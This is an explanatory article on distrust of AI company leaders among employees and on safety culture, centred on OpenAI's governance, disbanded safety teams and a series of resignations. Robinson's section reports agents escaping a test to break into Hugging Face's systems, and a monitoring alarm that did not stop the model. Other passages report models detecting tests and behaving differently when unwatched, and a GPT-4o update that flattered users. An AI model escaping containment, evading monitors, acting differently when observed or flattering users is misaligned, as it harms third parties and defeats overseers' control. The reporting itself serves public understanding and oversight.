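# Distrust of AI company leaders among technology employees, and what it means for safety culture

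## What trust, safety culture and whistleblowing mean in an AI company

Frontier AI companies, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some employees at these companies and elsewhere in the technology industry say they do not trust company leaders to decide how to build, release and use this technology. Some have resigned over this distrust, while others have stayed despite it. The executives respond that they take the dangers seriously and that their record shows it.

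Outsiders have trouble judging this dispute because they see much less than employees do. The public sees the released model and what the company chooses to publish about it, while employees also see the raw test results, the deadline for the tests and the argument over whether to wait. For example, in the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Anyone who worked alongside the team could say which account is more accurate, but outsiders can't tell from the two statements alone.

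An employee's trust in the leadership is therefore evidence that outsiders otherwise lack. It is not neutral, since employees own shares, hold grudges and know their own part of the company best. Paul Christiano (2026), a safety researcher, asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, when he had just joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. This is a good standard, but much of what outsiders would need to verify is still visible only inside the companies.

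### Trust, and how an employee can lose it

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's widely cited *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. By this definition, an engineer who goes along with a release only because an outside auditor will check it is cooperating without trust. Being able to predict what a boss will do is not enough for trust either. The paper gives the example of a superior who always "shoots the messenger". Staff know how their superior will react to bad news, so they keep it to themselves. By the same reasoning, staying in a job and doing it well does not show that an employee trusts the leadership.

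In the model, trust depends partly on the employee, because some people trust more readily than others. The rest depends on how the employee judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain. Benevolence means good will towards the employee, beyond any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles the employee finds acceptable.

Suppose an AI company has publicly promised to spend two weeks testing whether each new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon before selling it. After a rival announces a launch, the chief executive cuts the test to four days. The engineers who run the test have to decide how to interpret the change.

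One engineer doubts the chief executive's ability. The engineer thinks the chief executive raises money brilliantly but does not grasp that testers often find dangerous answers late, once they have learned how to coax them out. This doubt does not imply bad faith. A colleague doubts the chief executive's benevolence, and thinks the chief executive understands the point but does not much mind, because other people will bear the consequences of a mistake. The model has to be extended to cover this second doubt, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind good will towards the employee, whereas employees of AI companies often worry on behalf of the public. The narrower sense still applies to anyone wondering whether the boss will protect the person who writes down that four days of testing is too short.

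A third engineer may think the chief executive is competent and kind but doubt their integrity, because the company promised two weeks of testing and did four days. If someone then edits the published promise to read "appropriate testing", that doubt grows. A chief executive who had always openly put speed first would be consistent, but an engineer who rejects that principle would doubt their integrity at least as much.

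The remedy for an employee's distrust depends on whether they doubt a leader's ability or integrity. A better briefing, or a deputy who knows the subject, can address a doubt about ability. A doubt about integrity is harder to address because the obvious response is a new promise, which the employee is unlikely to believe.

Some field evidence supports the model. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised it. The system affected trust through employees' judgements of management's ability, benevolence and integrity. Appraising staff is very different from deciding whether to release a dangerous product, so the study supports the structure of the model more than any particular claim about AI companies. The 1995 paper also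 predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people have seen much of each other's benevolence. That would apply to a recent hire who knows the chief executive mainly through public promises.

### Distrust, disagreement and low morale

If one of the engineers believes that the chief executive weighed the evidence honestly but got the answer wrong, that is disagreement. It becomes distrust when the engineer expects the company to break its word again or to act against the people relying on it.

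Philosophers have tried to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Katherine Hawley ties trust to commitments, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. If a colleague merely happens to bring lunch that you can share, you may come to rely on it, but you have grounds for feeling betrayed when there is none only if the colleague led you to count on it. Annette Baier had earlier drawn a similar line, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, arguing that people can betray us when we trust them but only disappoint us when we merely rely on them. An AI company that publishes detailed safety promises therefore gives its staff more to feel betrayed by than one that never promised anything, so the loudest complaints of broken trust do not necessarily come from the most careless company.

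Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Karen Jones described the two as contraries with "a neutral space" between them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*). A new employee with no opinion of the board is in that space, and a survey that counts everyone who does not express trust as distrustful will misclassify that employee.

Researchers disagree about whether one person can trust and distrust the same party at once. Roy Lewicki and co-authors hold that this is possible and perhaps common. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman reply that people trust others in some domains and not in others. For example, an employee might trust the chief executive to raise money but not to set a release date. In *Trust and distrust*, Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill tested the question on 56 employees of two British local authorities that were being reorganised. Participants sorted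 cards naming feelings, including "trusting" and "distrustful", then explained their choices in interviews. The card sort gave little evidence that the two feelings co-exist, although the interviews suggested that people attach different expectations to each. The sample was small and drawn from local government rather than AI companies, but the findings suggest that what reduces distrust may not build trust. Dropping a harsh clause from an employment contract, for example, could make employees less suspicious of their leaders without giving them a reason to trust them.

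Low morale is different from distrust. An engineer may be exhausted by long weeks or angry about pay and still believe everything the chief executive says. Contented, well-paid engineers can also distrust the chief executive completely.

### Safety culture

The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. A group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Other writers then used it without an agreed meaning, and the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. An organisation has a safety culture when its arrangements and its people's attitudes give safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The original definition referred to nuclear plants, but the agency's 2016 version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), does not.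 Accident investigators had already applied the idea to other industries. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, independent inquiries found a deficient safety culture behind both the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

Almost any company would claim to fit the definition, and the advisory group expected managers to answer "But this is what we do already". Much of INSAG-4 therefore describes things that an inspector could look for:

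- The written safety policy puts safety above production and project schedules where they conflict.
- An internal unit, independent of the operators, scrutinises their work and reports to senior management.
- Incentives do not depend on output alone.
- Staff ask what could go wrong before they start a task.
- Managers do not punish mistakes in a way that teaches people to hide them.

For an AI company, the production schedule is the release date. Staff learn how seriously the company takes its safety policy when following it would delay a launch.

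The psychologist James Reason thought the IAEA's definition described an ideal but not how to reach it. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) proposed building a safety culture out of practices. The goal is an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know what is currently making it safe or unsafe. Disasters are too rare to teach them this, so they have to learn it from near misses and routine checks. That requires a reporting culture, in which staff willingly report such events, including their own errors. Staff who fear punishment won't do this, so Reason insisted on a just culture, with a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. In a flexible culture, whoever knows most about the problem takes control during an emergency, and the usual hierarchy resumes afterwards. In a learning culture, people draw the right conclusions from the reports and carry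 out large reforms when these are needed.

A just culture still holds people responsible for recklessness. Reason (1998) argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that workers would not find a "no blame" rule credible, because they know which colleagues are reckless. To separate error from recklessness, Reason recommended asking whether someone with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, blame serves no purpose. An AI company might ask this about an engineer who left a model under test connected to the internet. In European aviation, the *Just Culture Manifesto*, which SKYbrary hosts, applies the same thinking to anyone who reports a harmful situation, not only to those who made the error.

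Reason also held that an ideal safety culture keeps working regardless of the leaders' personalities or current commercial pressures. By that standard, a company whose safety depends on its staff trusting one chief executive has a weak safety culture, even if that trust is justified. The comparison with older industries is imperfect, because reactor operators work within known physical limits, whereas AI developers are still working out what to measure, and colleagues can disagree in good faith about whether a worrying test result was a near miss.

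### Speaking up and staying silent

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or contradicting the boss. This is different from closeness, because a cohesive group can suppress disagreement, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper. It is also different from trust in the leadership. A researcher may speak freely at the team's weekly meeting and still expect the chief executive to bury the findings.

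Employee silence means withholding a concern about work from people who could act on it. From outside, it looks the same as contentment, so it is hard to infer anything from most staff at a company not having complained.

An internal channel is a company's own route for raising a concern, such as a hotline, a named officer or a board committee. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. That person may be a director, a regulator or a journalist, so whistleblowing can happen inside the company. A resignation letter that announces a loss of faith but reveals no wrongdoing or danger is public criticism, not whistleblowing. Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, a lost promotion or quiet exclusion from interesting work.

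### Who decides

Mayer and colleagues complain that research on trust often fails to specify who is trusting whom. "The leadership" of an AI company is similarly vague, because it could mean the chief executive, the board or the investors. The chief executive usually makes or approves the decision to release a model. The board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. Investors have no vote on a release, but they fund the next model and expect a return.

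OpenAI has one of the more complex governance structures. Its business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

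The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole organisation and has considerable powers on paper. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Directors of the business may not weigh shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of the restructuring, also reads the terms as allowing directors to consider only the mission in these decisions.

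Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the business, which weakens the safeguard. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, while Transformer observed that the Foundation's directors largely defer to the chief executive, Sam Altman. When Christiano became a director in September 2026, the Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment meant that two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the business's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website. A committee that can stop a launch is a real safeguard only if its members are willing to overrule colleagues from the other board, and outsiders cannot tell from the documents whether they are.

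Other companies divide authority differently. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. At Anthropic, a trust elects part of the board, and the trustees own no shares in the company.

Most of these companies also publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes this policy itself and can change it. The two-week promise in the invented example would appear in such a document.

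### What binds the staff

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. An employee whose grant vests evenly over four years loses half of it by resigning after two. If the company is not listed on a stock exchange, even vested shares are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so former employees may have reason to stay on good terms with it. Confidentiality agreements forbid staff to reveal test results, plans and technical details. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid criticism, even if it is based only on public facts. Shares also affect the testimony of employees who defend the company, because a good reputation raises the value of what they own.

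These pressures, and the grievances employees hold, differ from group to group. Safety researchers study how models fail and run the tests. They tend to complain about hurried evaluations, scarce resources for safety work and promises set aside for a launch, and they often have direct knowledge of the events. Other staff at AI companies, such as product engineers, salespeople and policy specialists, may know little about a given test but a great deal about customers or lobbying. The wider technology workforce includes people at cloud and software firms who have never seen an unreleased model. They more often object to military contracts, surveillance and the loss of their own jobs, and they can be well informed on those subjects. A protest by one group is therefore weak evidence about matters that only another group knows well. For example, a petition from cloud engineers against a defence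 contract does little to show whether a laboratory tested its latest model properly.

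## The case that AI company leaders have lost their employees' trust

Most people who have publicly said they no longer trust an AI company's leaders were safety staff, board members or executives, usually at OpenAI. They accuse those leaders of not being candid with the directors who oversee them, breaking promises about safety, and racing to build more powerful systems while knowing the danger.

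### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board could overrule him for the sake of the nonprofit's mission, but it relied on him and his staff to learn what the company was doing. If directors cannot rely on the chief executive's account of a safety review, they don't know when to use that power.

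The directors gave no examples at the time, but details came out over the following years. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A 2025 article in The Atlantic drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary of the article, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the board had also discovered that Altman was not forthcoming about a breach of protocols set by the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, told three other directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". AGI, or artificial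 general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

Three days after the dismissal, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 500 people signed at first, and the total soon passed 700 out of about 770. Altman returned within days and most of the old board left, as Platformer recounted in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

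Employees had several reasons to sign the letter, so it is weaker evidence that they trusted Altman than it appears. Some were loyal to him because he had led the company when it produced ChatGPT a year earlier, and the board was asking them to accept a grave accusation without evidence. Many also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have ended the sale. Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, so they risked less by threatening to leave.

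The signatories stressed their anger at the board, writing that they could not work for "people that lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also alleged that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Toner later suggested that fear was also a motive. In her account, employees believed that the company would end unless Altman returned immediately, and some worried about retaliation if they did not support him.

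No survey separates these motives, but two signatures show that people could sign the letter without believing Altman was honest. Sutskever signed it after voting for the dismissal. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had briefly made interim chief executive, also signed. Both later described their doubts about Altman under oath.

OpenAI responded formally in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed Altman's dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between him and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It said WilmerHale had concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and the new board expressed full confidence in him.

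The accusation could still be true, because a chief executive can mislead a board without doing anything that obliges it to dismiss him. According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the inquiry produced no written report. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of what the lawyers found.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Several of these people testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission to make money. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

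Murati's evidence was among the most damaging to Altman. In a video deposition, a lawyer asked her whether by the autumn of 2023 she had thought Altman was honest. She paused for a long time and answered "Not always", The Standard reported in *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. She added that Altman had undermined her work and pitted other executives against one another. Jurors also saw a memo in which she complained to Altman of "constant panic" and of an approach that amounted to doing everything, fast. *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (Invezz, 2026) dates the memo to 2022. If that is right, Murati complained well before the board crisis gave anyone a reason to take sides.

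Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader. In an earlier deposition, he described a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He acknowledged that much of the material had come from Murati and that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. The agreement between his account and Murati's is therefore weaker corroboration than if they had gathered the evidence separately.

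Several witnesses, including former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley, reported concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned it. Altman denied on the stand that he was dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a social media post because lying under oath is a crime, but the witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever each founded an AI company after leaving OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. Witnesses with continuing ties to OpenAI had reasons to defend it. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed under cross-examination that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Testimony about particular events, such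 as what a director learned and when, is more useful than a witness's judgment of whether someone is "honest" in general, because other witnesses and company records can confirm or contradict it.

OpenAI dismissed Musk's case as sour grapes from a competitor who had started xAI in 2023. It closed its own case with recorded depositions from two of Altman's critics, McCauley and Murati, which it offered as evidence that the company's leaders had believed massive outside investment was necessary. Both could doubt Altman's candour and still support OpenAI's explanation for taking the money.

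On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal, the news agency UNB reported. Because the case turned on timing, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not rule on the board's 2023 accusation that Altman, the chief executive, had not been candid.

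### The promised computing power and the disbanded teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Alignment researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models. They compete for it with colleagues who are training the next product, so the share they receive is a fair measure of the company's priorities.

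Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team together, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that OpenAI had for years let its safety culture take "a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He said the team had struggled to get computing power for crucial research. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

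Altman publicly replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams and gave Leike's responsibilities to John Schulman, a co-founder. In August 2024 Altman wrote that the company remained committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company".

Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends partly on how one reads it. The pledge covered four years, so a low share in the first ten months does not prove that the company would have missed the total. The 20% also referred to the computing power secured by July 2023, which soon became a small part of what OpenAI had. Altman's later wording was more generous because it did not fix the total at the 2023 level, but it was also much looser about what counted. "Safety work" across a company can include filtering abusive messages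 in a product, whereas the original promise was for research on controlling superhuman systems. OpenAI could therefore meet the new version without doing any of the research that Leike's team had expected to do. It has not published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

Fortune (2024) later named eight other researchers who had left, including Schulman, who had held Leike's responsibilities for about three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, estimated that about half of the staff working on AI's long-term risks had left.

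OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful systems. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group under Achiam that promoted the company's stated mission to employees and the public. It reassigned the members and described the change as routine reorganisation. Achiam became chief futurist. He left in July, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026).

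Critics see a pattern in these decisions, but some cases are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI had made a public promise about Superalignment, and a leader of the team said the company had starved it of resources. Mission Alignment did little technical work, so its end shows less about how OpenAI tests its models. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage cited a wish for independence and more freedom to publish, and called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. Counting him among those who left in protest would overstate the case.

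Altman explained the exodus of safety researchers by telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. According to Tech Brew, he added that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". If Altman thinks traditional safety research is misguided, he might reasonably fund less of it, but he would be disagreeing with the researchers to whom OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power.

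Employees who believe that a company breaks its promises also doubt the promises it has not yet broken. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence answers. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Hitzig worried the commercial incentives created by advertising would lead the company to break these pledges.

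### The exit agreements

The best-documented complaint against OpenAI is that, from at least 2019, it asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay they had already earned. For many employees, that equity made up most of what the company had paid them. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed.

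Kotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He then talked to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who published the story on 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his criticism.

Altman apologised within a day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. OpenAI removed the provisions, released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and promised not to cancel their vested shares.

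The documents show what the terms were and that Altman signed some of the papers behind them. Chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have drafted, so his signature does not prove that he had read the relevant clauses. If he knew of the terms, his apology was misleading, and if he did not, the company had silenced departing staff for years without its chief executive noticing.

Because of the agreements, some former employees could not criticise OpenAI before 2024 without risking their savings, so any silence from them does not necessarily show that they trusted its leaders.

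### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The other six, four of them still at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

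The signatories argued that AI companies held important information about the risks of their systems and had little obligation to share it. Employees could fill the gap, but "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", they wrote, except to the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
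2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

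The fourth principle, the most demanding, would require a company to tolerate employees releasing confidential material if they had tried the other routes without success. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing such material unnecessarily, and that they should not have to go public once an adequate anonymous process existed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's new Safety and Security Committee. It had already met part of the first principle by dropping the non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared. A company-run hotline does not meet the second principle, which calls for a way to reach people outside the company.

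The letter is better evidence that some employees distrusted their employers than of anything in particular the employers had done, because it described no specific incident. The confidentiality agreements explain some of that vagueness, but readers still have nothing to check. The 13 signatories also did not speak for the industry. At about the same time, Platformer observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there remained highly sought after.

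### Jacob Coxon and the race

In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three have continued to build more powerful systems, and critics therefore accuse them of racing. In the critics' view, each company continues because it expects a less careful competitor to win if it stops.

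Leaders can lose their employees' trust without being dishonest. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Adler argued that even if a company truly wants to develop AGI responsibly, its rivals can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, blamed OpenAI more directly. He said he had not wanted to end up "working for the Titanic of AI", according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

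Far more people heard the argument from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can improve itself.

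In Stanciuc's summary, Coxon argued that researchers can see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He did not call the companies' safety work a sham, but he argued that it was not enough to counter that pressure and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such a technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company.

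Coxon also gave up money. He told Axios in an interview, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, answering a common suspicion that warnings about all-powerful AI are a way to advertise it. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly, so criticising it went against his own financial interest.

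In the same interview, he conceded that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and said his concern was about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He thought rivalry was already distorting people's judgment, and described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. He also worried that models had become harder to check because they now detect when someone is testing them.

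Coxon's charge against Anthropic is therefore a forecast about what competition will make it do. As a pretraining researcher, he was well placed to judge how fast models are improving, but four months is a short time to learn how a company makes release decisions. His decision to forfeit his shares is good evidence that he believed what he said, though it does not make his forecast more accurate. His account contains no proof that Anthropic has already behaved recklessly, but people who think competition reliably erodes caution will not be much reassured by the lack of a scandal so far.

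Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about the resignation. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. In the weeks after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan. In doing so, they accepted a good part of Coxon's diagnosis, since a company that could safely slow down alone would not need its rivals to agree. Their position also lets each company present its own speed as a problem that only collective action can solve.

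### David Robinson and trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and criticized the company's practices. He had led transparency work on its safety team, helped draft its current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, writing that "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). The essay appeared on 3 October 2026, a day after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

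Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Some safeguards improve only after something has gone wrong, so the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", Robinson wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The failures also become more serious as the systems become more capable. A company can apologise for a chatbot's offensive answer and correct it, but it might not get a second attempt after a much larger failure. Robinson asked readers to imagine AI agents behaving like ransomware gangs that never sleep and locking up hospitals' computers, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

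His main example was a real incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, but Robinson wrote that they soon failed again. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. The details of this second failure come from *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese retelling of the essay by the technology outlet 新智元, which is sensational in tone but more detailed than most English reports.

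Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that a single human mistake could not lead to disaster. An unanswered alarm, for example, would trigger an automatic shutdown. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with practical experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He also thought the pressure to change would have to come from outside, because people inside were too rushed to consider large reforms.

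He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, wrote that they tried to make good choices, and did not accuse them of bad faith. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, his criticism is mainly a doubt about ability. OpenAI could address it by hiring people from aviation and nuclear power and giving them authority over its launches.

The nuclear comparison fits some dangers better than others. Automatic shutdowns and independent checks would help with a runaway agent even if nobody understood why it was acting that way. They would help less with a model that behaved well during tests and badly afterwards, because nobody can yet reliably detect this. Robinson seems to have recognised the gap. Besides borrowing from older industries, he called for a new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted companies to develop it before building significantly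 stronger systems.

Some readers doubted Robinson's motives, and 爱范儿 reported online demands that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but wealth better explains why someone can afford to resign than what they say afterwards. Wealth also has no bearing on whether an alarm went unanswered for two and a half hours, which OpenAI's records could confirm. Robinson's claim about his colleagues' experience covers only the people he met. His view that the culture is broken is one person's judgment, although he saw 12 launches from the inside.

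OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That week it had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, and it had also stopped training its most advanced models. Cancelling a launch is expensive, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI will release anything to stay ahead.

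However, holding back a release does not prevent failures that happen before it. The agents that reached Hugging Face were in a test, and the alarm that Robinson described sounded during training. OpenAI responded to that part of his case by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

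## The companies' answer to their critics

OpenAI's reply to Robinson is part of a wider defence. Leaders of AI companies argue that releasing models in steps exposes faults while they are still small, that they do slow down when safety requires it, and that they publish their own failures. They also argue that a company that stopped alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Like their critics, these leaders have interests of their own. In August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so each had reason to look careful and to keep launching products.

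### Releasing models in steps

In his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued for iterative deployment. He wrote that a company learns to handle powerful AI by releasing systems frequently and correcting problems quickly. He also argued that modest steps give the public and governments time to adapt, while a company that built in secret and then released a far stronger system would force everyone to adjust at once.

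The approach worked reasonably well in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users noticed within days that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI restored the old version. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off. It had gone ahead because other results looked good, though it could have discovered the problem before the launch by following up on the testers' concerns.

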